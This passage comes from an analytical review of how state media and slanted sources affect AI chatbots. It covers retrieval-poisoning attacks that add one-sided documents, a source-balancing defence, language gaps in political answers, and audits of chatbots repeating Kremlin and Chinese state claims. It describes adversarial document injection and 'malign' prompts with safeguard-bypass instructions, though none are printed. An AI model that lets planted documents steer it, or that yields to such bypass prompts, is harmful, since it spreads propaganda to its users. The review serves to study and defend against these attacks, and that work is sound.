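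On the territorial markets, three models that did not know the outcomes initially leaned towards Russian capture, with seven-day predictions averaging 2.0 percentage points above the price the market later reached. With the English material, the difference rose to 3.4 points. The increase was clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 2.4 points, and GPT-5 mini, at 1.4. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 0.5 points, which could be chance. When the English material moved a prediction towards capture, the move was wrong 64 to 72 percent of the time across all the models tested.

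That error rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 3 of the 65 territorial markets ended with the event happening. Prices on the rest eventually had to fall to zero, so almost anything that pushed predictions upwards would have been wrong more often than right.

The same problem affects the study's main control. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had training data from after the events, yet when it raised a prediction, it was wrong just as often. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the text and not from the models' ignorance of the events. But with so few captures, we would also expect any model to have a high error rate when it raised its predictions. The rise in the average prediction after the models received the English material is better evidence that the text had an effect.

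The market is also a biased benchmark. Its prices overestimated Russian capture by 3.5 points compared with what happened, so the models' errors were probably larger against reality than against the market. But the 3.5-point estimate is based on three captures and could easily be off.

Accurate reporting could produce this lean through the choice of subjects, because reporters have more to write about when an army advances than when the front line doesn't move. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the phrase "advance into" appeared 77 times near a mention of Russia and never near a mention of Ukraine. Some of that wording must come from the questions and from the war itself, in which Russia was the side trying to take towns. Khandoga and colleagues did not check individual articles for accuracy or slant, so they cannot separate loaded wording from the ordinary habits of war reporting.

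Adding Ukrainian material then reduced the average lean from 3.4 points to 3.2, which removed about a seventh of what the English material had added. The new sources, all chosen for their Ukrainian perspective, included daily reports from the armed forces' General Staff and about 47,000 posts from 16 Telegram channels. The General Staff is the military command of a country at war, so content from a government reduced the measured bias here. On the diplomatic markets, where military sources contained little relevant information, the same material made the predictions of both Gemini 2.5 models less accurate.

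### True answers to a different question

A document can also mislead by answering a question close to the one the user asked. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture. The system finds an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and names that film as the winner.

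The researchers added accurate documents of this kind to the search results given to AI agents. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and test. The largest drop was 17.3 points, for Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points on the same test. On a different test, Gemini's accuracy rose by 9.3 points because it could use the extra documents as clues. Telling GPT-5 mini to check what each document supports reduced how often it gave the neighbouring answer from 20.7 to 14.3 percent.

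These questions had right answers, so the experiment measured mistakes, not slant. But state media can cause the same kind of mistake. For example, Russian reports on Crimea's 2014 referendum give the official count correctly. If a system used them to answer whether most Crimeans freely supported joining Russia, it would be giving the answer to a different question.

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems with political claims. The researchers asked eight models, most of them now old, whether statements by US presidential candidates were true, and supplied Reddit posts as evidence. All the models did worse with the posts than with no documents, and people were misled less often than the models. Many of the misleading posts relied on framing or omission, but the researchers counted a post as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. These posts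 were therefore selected for their effect on a model, and some may contain plain falsehoods.

### Balancing the sources

Since each document may be accurate on its own, a remedy has to assess the documents as a set. Yang and colleagues built one that runs after the documents are retrieved and before the answer is written. A small model labels each of the 20 top-ranked documents as for the proposal, against it or neutral. The system then picks the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document. If it cannot fill a place, it searches down to the 50th document, then uses the next most relevant document regardless of its label. It also tells the model that writes the answer that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the best evidence on each side.

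The researchers tested the two parts separately and together. At the highest share of added documents, the stance scores were:

| Method | Documents added for | Documents added against |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balancing only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balancing and instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction alone had little effect, because it cannot add an argument that is missing from the documents. Balancing produced most of the improvement, and the two together left scores close to zero. With the other four models, the full method left scores between +0.045 and +0.063 after an attack with supporting documents, and between −0.034 and +0.043 after an attack with opposing documents.

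Balancing works without identifying or removing the added texts, and it still supplied about one of them per question on average. A standard method for avoiding repetitive results supplied slightly fewer, but its score after the attack with opposing documents was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing without the instruction. Five documents can differ in wording and evidence while all taking the same side, so selecting for variety alone does not guarantee that both sides are included.

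The method also adds little delay. Labelling 20 documents took about 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5 percent of the time needed to write an answer. On the clean index, using the method raised a model's ratings of how well the answers covered relevant arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Its ratings for accuracy and support from sources barely changed.

The defence's weak point is labelling, although about nine in ten of the added texts got the right label. In one case, several added texts favoured electronic voting machines, and two of them did so by attacking online voting. The labelling model misclassified both as opposed because of their negative language, so they filled places reserved for the other side. The final set had four documents in favour, one neutral and none against, and it included more of the added texts than it had without the defence. State media often praise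 their own government by criticising a rival, so this error could be common in political news.

### When the evidence is lopsided

A quota of two documents for, two against and one neutral makes sense only if both sides deserve similar weight. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. One question that Wu and Saxena suggest an attacker might target is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. Extensive trials support its safety, but a quota would still give two of the five places to documents that question it, provided the system could find them.

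The added instruction offers some protection, because it calls for a balanced answer only if the question is genuinely contested. But the model has to judge that from five documents, and two documents on each side look like a close contest even if one pair represents a tiny minority. If a government published a few articles denying a well-documented massacre, the quota could reserve two places for the denial, whereas ordinary ranking might have given it none.

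Yang and colleagues chose only contested questions for their test. Their method does not include a way to recognise such questions, which a public chatbot would need. Governments also disagree about which questions are open. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both treat Crimea's status as settled, but in opposite ways.

Even for contested questions, a stance score of zero is a rough target. A system that argued strongly for one side on half the questions and for the other side on the rest would average zero while giving every user a one-sided answer. The score also depends on how the researchers worded the questions, since the same position counts as "for" when the question is "Should the state ban X?" and "against" when it is "Should the state allow X?"

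Wu and Saxena measure bias as the change from the answer the system would have given without the added passages, so they don't have to define neutrality. This works when someone adds documents to a collection that was acceptable before. It is less useful for state media, which may have dominated coverage of a subject for years. If Arden's news agency has always supplied most of the articles about Corrin, the answer before any attack already favors Arden.

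Mixing sources from different governments has limits. When Li and colleagues retrieved from the pooled state media of all the claimants, answers became more consistent across languages for every model, but agreement with Wikipedia was lower than with any other kind of retrieval they tried. Pooling also doesn't set a quota for each government, so the most relevant articles can still come mostly from the one that publishes the most.

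A quota would limit that numerical advantage, but it controls only which side each document takes. Two articles for Arden and two for Belmar could all cover the treaty and the years since 1951 without mentioning that the islanders voted. To catch that omission, the system would have to compare the facts in the documents with a source outside the set.

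## Whether chatbots answer differently in different languages

Researchers need an outside source to catch an omission, but they can look for other signs of slant by asking a chatbot the same question in two languages and checking whether the answers take different sides. Such a difference is a language gap. If press control shapes what models learn, the gap should be widest for the governments that control the press most tightly.

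### Why press control could produce a gap

A model trained on many languages keeps what it learns from each one partly separate. Chinese and English text breaks into different tokens, so the model draws more heavily on what it learned from Chinese pages when it answers a question in Chinese. In the training experiment by Waight and colleagues, scripted Chinese news changed answers in Chinese more than answers in English, which fits this account.

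Suppose that, in the invented dispute over Corrin, most text in Arden's language comes from Arden's controlled press, while English pages about the island come from many countries. A chatbot would then be expected to lean further towards Arden when asked in Arden's language than when asked in English. Researchers usually compare other languages with English because it dominates the training data.

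If a chatbot answers differently in different languages, the state's press may be the cause, but so may sincere opinion, a change of emphasis in translation, or post-training that differs by language. To show that the state's press is responsible, researchers need comparisons in which these explanations predict different results.

### Chinese and English answers about China

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 open-ended questions about leaders, institutions and political systems in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that both in each pair were in the same language, which hid the language of the original prompt. Nine research assistants picked the answer that reflected more positively on its subject. On 70 questions about China, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3 percent of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, about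 what guessing would produce, so prompting in Chinese did not simply make answers more favorable in general.

The team next had language models judge answers to 828 questions about six countries. The share of questions about China on which the Chinese-prompted answer won was:

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
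| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model had the wider gap. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Several models also answered more favorably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This may be because they were trained on text from a press that is friendly to both governments, but the audit did not trace the difference to particular text.

To test whether ordinary users would see the same gap, the researchers collected 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Again, every model tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a separate sample of political requests from WildChat, 30 percent were for information or opinions and half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work,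 which can carry slant to readers who never used the chatbot.

The judges rated favourability and did not check facts. An answer could win by leaving out a true criticism, using kinder words or making a false claim, so these percentages do not separate accurate but slanted answers from false ones.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. In these countries, the domestic press probably supplies much of the political text in the national language that models are trained on. The researchers asked roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

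The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models tended to be slightly more critical in the national language than in English.

The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. This check mattered because English-language writing about an authoritarian government may be unusually hostile, which alone could make answers in the national language look favourable. The researchers also asked about China and the United States in all the languages, to check whether some languages produce more flattering answers about any government. The pattern was specific to questions about the speakers' own country.

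The result is still a correlation, and countries with an unfree press have other things in common. Four of the 37 countries are in Central Asia, where the national languages have relatively little text online. Russia and the Arab countries are not in the sample, although controlled outlets supply most of the state media pages in Russian and Arabic.

### The repeat with newer models

The companies had largely retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated the audits with nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion site, reports that every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models from different developers judged the answers, whereas the original audit used one judge for each company's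 models.

*Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, repeats the 37-country comparison and again finds more favourable answers in the national language where the press is less free. The team's article in Good Authority shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China.

The old and new percentages are not directly comparable because the two audits handled refusals differently. In the original audit, the judge compared refusals with full answers and usually preferred the full answers. The repeat dropped any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions in the cross-national audit, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. If a model refuses the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones may misrepresent the gap between its answers in the two languages. Dropping refused questions also leaves out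 cases where a model refuses in only one language, a difference that matters to users.

### One war in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) covers a single subject, Russia's war in Ukraine, in far more languages. In September 2026, Chupilkin asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian statements about the war and ten matching pro-Ukrainian ones. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement assigns substantial responsibility for the war to NATO's expansion, and the pro-Ukrainian one assigns it to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model answered each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 scores in total.

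Chupilkin summarised each language with one number:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The scale runs from −100 to +100, and a negative balance means the answers lean towards Ukraine. The balance was negative in every language, at −70.49 in Ukrainian, −53.87 in Swedish, −44.97 in Russian and −42.72 in Mandarin Chinese. So someone who asks in Russian still gets answers that favour Ukraine's side, but by a smaller margin than someone who asks in Ukrainian.

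The gap between the Ukrainian and Russian scores is large, at 25.5 points, and the Ukrainian score is the more unusual of the two. When Chupilkin assigned languages to countries, the average country scored −47.92. Russian is only 3 points from that average, and Ukrainian is almost 23. If Russian state media were the main cause of the gap, we would expect Russian to stand out more. The Ukrainian score could reflect Ukrainian state media, but it could equally reflect what people write about a country that has invaded theirs.

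Chupilkin then compared the countries' scores with their politics:

| Comparison | Countries | Correlation with balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.57 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.38 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.71 |

Countries whose languages produced relatively Russia-leaning answers tended to have publics that liked Russia more and governments that gave Ukraine less. The relationship with UN votes is weak and accounts for about 15 percent of the variation. The published margins of error treat the list of countries as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from which countries were included. For the correlation with public opinion, the published range is 0.44 to 0.62, but a standard calculation for a sample of 35 countries would give roughly 0.29 to 0.76.

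Poor comprehension of some languages may be a simpler explanation for part of the map. A model that barely understands a question may give similar scores to both statements in a pair, which moves the balance towards zero and, on this scale, looks like a move towards Russia. Sango, which is spoken mainly in the Central African Republic and has very little text online, was the language closest to zero, at −27.31. The country's overall score was −38.25. If that is the average of its two official languages, Sango and French, then French scored about −49, close to the average country. Chupilkin points to Russian military personnel in the country as a possible parallel, but poor comprehension of Sango could produce the same score. Poor comprehension explains the aid comparison less well, because most of the donors are European countries with plenty of text in their languages.

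### The same facts in different words

A score for agreement doesn't measure how an answer presents its facts. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, came closer to testing for slanted content by asking ChatGPT 5.2 to analyse the same document once in Russian and once in Ukrainian, with prompts of the same meaning. The document was the English version of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

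Both analyses identified the same features of the statement, the same kinds of signatories and the same audiences at home and abroad. In Russian, however, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" whose "ideological supervision" replaced the will of the voters. In Ukrainian, it described a "professionalized pro-Western civic elite" restraining power from below. The Russian wording resembles Russian state media's standard portrayal of such groups as foreign-funded and unelected.

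This is the clearest example of answers that differ by language in their framing but largely share the same facts. But the study covers only one document and one chatbot, and Smirnov interpreted the texts by close reading instead of having blinded raters score them. ChatGPT's web interface can search, so the wording might have come from pages it found in each language and not only from its training.

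In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 24 political issues. They translated the questions on 18 of these issues into the languages of the societies involved. For example, they asked about the Aegean islands in both Turkish and Greek. Where the parties spoke different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. Changing the language altered the models' stances more effectively than supplying opposing arguments or rewording the question.

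However, no method changed the models' answers opposing the 2017 blockade of Qatar or describing Palestinians as oppressed. Kamińska and Klynina found a similarly stable answer when they tested four related models. When they asked in Russian for a careful analysis, every model gave the accepted account of Crimea's annexation 75 percent, although the models' answers about other claims differed widely. The researchers suggest that there is so much legal writing about Crimea that later training made no difference. If they are right, language gaps should be larger on disputes that fewer people have written about.

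### Sincere opinion or state media

If state influence isn't the cause, chatbots' answers most likely differ by language because people write favourably about their own countries. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports a broader pattern. When asked to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, the same model made different moral judgements depending on the language. Culture and history could produce such differences without any government's involvement.

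The 37-country comparison rules out the simplest form of this explanation, that people everywhere write kindly about their own governments, because the gap does not appear in countries with a free press. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of state news from the effects of other conditions common where the press is unfree. Citizens may censor themselves, critics may emigrate and write in English, and some authoritarian governments may be popular. Part of the correlation could also come from free countries, where the press publishes a lot of bad news about its own government.

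Chupilkin's correlation with public opinion also fits both explanations. A Russia-leaning answer might reflect what ordinary people think and post, or the state media that influenced their thinking, and a survey is not enough to determine which. Chupilkin acknowledges that the study did not trace any account of the war through training data.

State media probably contributes to the gap in Chinese, but nobody has estimated how much. The best evidence of its influence comes from the state wording in Chinese web text and the training experiment with scripted news, rather than from the language comparisons.

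Researchers could learn more by comparing chatbots' answers in the two Chinese scripts. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan, which has a free press, uses traditional ones. A wide difference between the answers would be hard to attribute to the language itself. It could still reflect sincere differences of opinion, which surveys in both places might help measure. Chupilkin has already collected answers in both scripts that could be used for one such comparison.

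### Translation and model judges

Translation always changes a question slightly. The Chinese word for an institution may sound more official than the English one, or a translator may soften an accusation. Chupilkin used automatic translation with automatic checks, which cannot guarantee that a statement is equally strong in Swedish and Sango. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares five models in three languages, warns against treating such estimates as the effect of language alone, because the form of the questionnaire changes with the language.

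Translation is unlikely to explain the gaps entirely. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* gave more than thirty models human-translated survey questions in eight European languages. The models still showed language-specific behaviour, though on some questions they agreed completely. In the study by Waight and colleagues, any general effect of translating between Chinese and English should also have appeared on the control questions. This check could have missed a distortion that affects only political terms about China.

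Model judges are a smaller worry. A judge may prefer answers from its own company's models, but both answers in each pair came from the same model, so this preference largely cancels out. The judges also saw every pair in both languages. For the questions about China and its comparison countries, correcting the judges' results with a sample labelled by three research assistants hardly changed the estimates. The human raters had already found the gap for GPT-3.5 without model judges. But those checks covered Chinese and English, and a judge may be less reliable in Turkmen or Haitian Creole. Chupilkin's design needs no judge, since the models give the scores themselves.

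### Post-training that differs by language

Companies do not disclose how their post-training varies between languages. They may employ people with different politics to rate answers in Chinese and in English, or apply rules in one market but not another. Some models in the repeat audit refused to answer questions about foreign leaders, citing a policy of non-interference, which they probably learned in post-training.

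Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. They tested seven small open models, each in a base version and a post-trained chat version. They gave the models short accounts of invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They varied the countries and asked in English, French and Chinese.

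In English, six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Post-training moved six of the seven models toward favouring the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base version had no significant preference about China, but its chat version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1. No other Chinese model clearly favoured China after post-training.

This is good evidence that post-training can create a national bias, but not that it creates the language gap. When Bladon and Bent switched from English to Chinese, five of the chat models became more favourable to China and two became less so. On average, the chat models did not shift significantly more than their base versions.

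The base models' results give some support to the pretraining explanation, since all seven were more favourable to China in Chinese before any post-training. The average shift would turn an even choice into a split of about 58 to 42. The two largest shifts came from the base versions of Mistral and GLM, whose results are the least reliable because Mistral hardly ever chose either of the offered answers and GLM may already have had some post-training. Without them, the split would be about 54 to 46.

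Even that small effect may come partly from the translations. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the incidents into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and a model may continue text in that style as Xinhua would. They also acknowledge that base models may have biases that a multiple-choice test does not reveal.

Later training can change how much a model's answers differ between languages. In Kamińska and Klynina's tests, switching from English to Russian moved two closely related models in opposite directions relative to the four-model mean. On average, Lapa, the Ukrainian-oriented model, gave the accepted account of each disputed claim 9.5 points less than that mean in English and 18.5 points less in Russian. Saiga, the Russian-oriented model, gave it 5.5 points more in English and 9 points more in Russian.

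Post-training is a less convincing explanation for the 37-country pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have had to train their models, perhaps without noticing, to describe authoritarian governments more favorably in those governments' own languages. It seems more likely that slant from pretraining persists more in languages that get little post-training. Post-training would then help explain why the gap is visible, but the slant would still come from the pretraining text.

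### Slant that the comparison misses

A small language gap can be misleading, because a model that favours a government equally in every language has no gap at all. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese-prompted answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59 percent of comparisons, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. The English answers described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official Chinese phrase. *Cross-Model Audit*, which ranks nine models' answers about China on a single scale, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro first in both languages, with about forty times the average odds of giving the more favourable answer.

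The comparison can also miss campaigns conducted in English. Russian state outlets publish far more in English than Ukrainian ones do, and the Israeli government's contractors built English websites. If such material shifted a model's English answers, the gap with another language could shrink, and an auditor who used English as the neutral baseline might conclude that the model had become fairer.

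Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026), in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, avoid that baseline by working entirely in English. They gave models neutral statements about events in the Russia–Ukraine war and measured whether the models' text was closer in meaning to Russian-oriented or Ukrainian-oriented reports of the same events. Each model had its own lean, which persisted across prompts and which standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect. Closeness to one side's reports doesn't prove that a model learned from them, since an accurate account may resemble the reports of whichever side described the event more accurately.

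Developers could also remove the gap between languages without removing its cause. Waight and colleagues note that a company might translate every question into English before answering, or post-train the model until its answers match across languages. Users in Turkmenistan and Britain would then get the same answer, but it could still contain any slant the model had learned from English text.

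## Whether chatbots with web search repeat state sources

Several organisations have measured how often chatbots with web search repeat what state outlets publish. Their headline figures range from 5 to 71 percent of answers, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things as repeating a claim. Nearly all of them tested false claims, so their results apply only indirectly to accurate but slanted content.

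### Two tests of the Pravda network

The best-known figure comes from a March 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its analysts Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that had appeared on the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. They put each claim to each chatbot in three ways. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards.

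Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the false claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately getting its content into the material chatbots retrieve. They linked this to the suspected tactic of LLM grooming.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less repetition. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each one four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site.

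They blamed the links on data voids, topics on which searches return little reliable coverage. If a story about weapons laboratories in Armenia appears only on pro-Kremlin sites, a chatbot that searches for it will find only those sites, whether or not anyone set out to influence it.

### Why one test found 33 percent and the other 5

The two teams found fairly similar rates of linking to the network. Sadeghi and Blachez counted links to its false stories in 56 of their 450 answers, or 12 percent, compared with 8 percent for Alyukov and colleagues. Their results differed much more in how many answers endorsed the false claims.

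The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain its answer and list its sources. Sadeghi and Blachez also asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned the app, which was never available in Ukraine.

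A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign requests for propaganda. A chatbot that complies has failed a safety test, but that doesn't show it would mislead someone who wanted the truth. Sadeghi and Blachez did not publish separate rates for the three wordings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 33 percent came from malign prompts. But when asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

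The scoring rules also differ. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim "only with a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Among the answers they scored as not confirming it, ten cited Pravda sites among conflicting reports and another ten called the claim unverified. Counting all 20 as confirmations would raise their rate only to about 10 percent. Some answers without Pravda links may have been just as hesitant, so applying NewsGuard's stricter rule to every answer could raise the rate further.

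Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of confusing falsehoods that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation. This is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's rules say that an answer counts as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts is stronger, because others cannot repeat the test without them.

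The choice of chatbots may matter too. Six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested, including Perplexity and Meta AI, were not in the later test. Five of the later test's 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been published almost seven weeks before the test, so a chatbot could have found NewsGuard's own rebuttals when it searched.

### Grooming and data voids can both be true

All 34 Pravda links appeared in answers to five narrow questions, such as whether an official from Zelensky's defence ministry had stolen $46 million. Three broad questions, including whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce links in answers to many kinds of question. They add that an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material on every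 subject.

That second argument is weak. A network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many data voids without aiming at any of them. An invented story also starts in one, because no reliable outlet has covered an event that never happened. Grooming through search could therefore produce the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. Data voids explain when a Pravda page reaches an answer, so they don't rule out grooming, which is a claim about why somebody published the page.

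NewsGuard's position allows for both gaps in online information and deliberate manipulation. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, June 2025), by one of the two NewsGuard authors, describes propaganda in its subtitle as exploiting such gaps. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* adds some evidence of intent, citing leaked documents that describe a Russian goal of shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine.

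Neither test shows that the network's pages caused the false answers. In NewsGuard's test, at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim did not link to a Pravda story, though some of those came from two chatbots that don't cite sources. In the other test, only four answers used Pravda links to support a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to a Pravda site. The same stories circulate on Russian state media and social networks, and a model can also make up support for a claim. The data void theory therefore explains the links better than it explains the false answers.

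Both teams tested chatbots that could search, so they could not separate what a chatbot retrieved from what its model had learned in training. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. Four days after the report, NewsGuard (2025) launched a service that supplies AI companies with data on foreign influence operations.

### How often chatbots cite Russian state outlets

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counted citations instead of false claims. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18 percent cited at least one source attributed to the Russian state. These sources included official channels, controlled outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and sites that hide their connection to the state.

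The share of answers that included a Russian state source rose from 11 percent for neutral questions to 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones. For example, one neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers. The malicious version was a request for examples of Ukraine "forcibly grabbing men off the street" to conscript them.

Maristany de las Casas attributes the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency of chatbots to reinforce the view expressed in a question. Ordinary search could have a similar effect, because a question worded like Russian state media will match articles that use the same words. Some malicious questions also asked for only one side, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. A chatbot could answer such a question accurately and still give a one-sided account.

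The language of the question made little difference. Russian state sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the language gaps in answers about China, because ISD counted sources rather than measuring how favourable the answers were, and it did not ask questions in Russian or Ukrainian.

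The subject mattered more, with nearly a quarter of answers about military recruitment citing a Russian state source and answers about Ukrainian refugees doing so least often. On war crimes, the chatbots more often had United Nations press releases and Reuters reports to cite. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids, where little reliable coverage exists, may explain the differences between subjects, though ISD did not measure how much reliable coverage each subject had.

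Only two links in ISD's test led to the Pravda network. ISD asked about broad subjects, so this fits the finding by Alyukov and colleagues that the network turns up mainly when a question resembles one of its stories. For broad questions about the war, established outlets such as RT may matter more. They publish a lot of ordinary news, which makes them a more likely source of slanted but accurate content.

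Chatbots may cite state outlets more because of web search than because of their language models. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced by the American broadcaster NPR with NewsGuard, compared the sources in AI answers with ordinary search results. Both included state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates.

Citation counts are also a rough measure of influence, since an answer may draw on a page it doesn't cite. NPR mentions research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

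### False claims in the 2026 audits

NPR's main test used 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each claim, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. An example of the second kind was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

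The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR counted everything else as a failure, including "muddled" answers that did only some of this. Meta AI, for example, presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

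In NPR's test, search engines failed more often than chatbots. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically, and a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the claim at all. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those they addressed.

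NewsGuard's own audit of pro-China claims found a similar rate in English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in English and Mandarin. When asked neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. These figures exclude malign prompts, so they are more comparable with NPR's than the 33 percent from March 2025 is.

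Rates for single chatbots are much less reliable, because each one gave only 20 such answers per language. Meta's rate rose from 10 percent in English to 25 percent in Mandarin, a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin.

Lin and Blachez attribute the overall gap between English and Mandarin answers to differences in sources. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of one. When asked in Mandarin, it said they had and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Nine Mandarin answers cited the Chinese site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, while no English answer cited any Sputnik site.

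The chatbots also repeated false claims about Taiwan 35 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for false claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that this is because few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news. For claims about Taiwan, the rate rose only from 33 percent in English to 38 percent in Mandarin, while for claims about the West it rose from 15 to 25 percent. Asking in English doesn't help much if a subject has little reliable coverage in English either.

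Another audit took all its claims from one outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner Group, set it up in 2021 as a fake human rights organisation, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 of the outlet's stories in English, French and German. *AI Manipulation*, by Miller, a co-author of the Demos report, gives the total as 3,000 answers.

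Demos found that 16.6 percent of the answers could serve the outlet's interests because they repeated its claims uncritically, endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims. The remaining 30.9 percent discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source. The stories were extreme, such as a claim that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, so an answer could often be obviously wrong. But failing to tell users about the source also matters when the content is accurate, because they never learn who was behind it.

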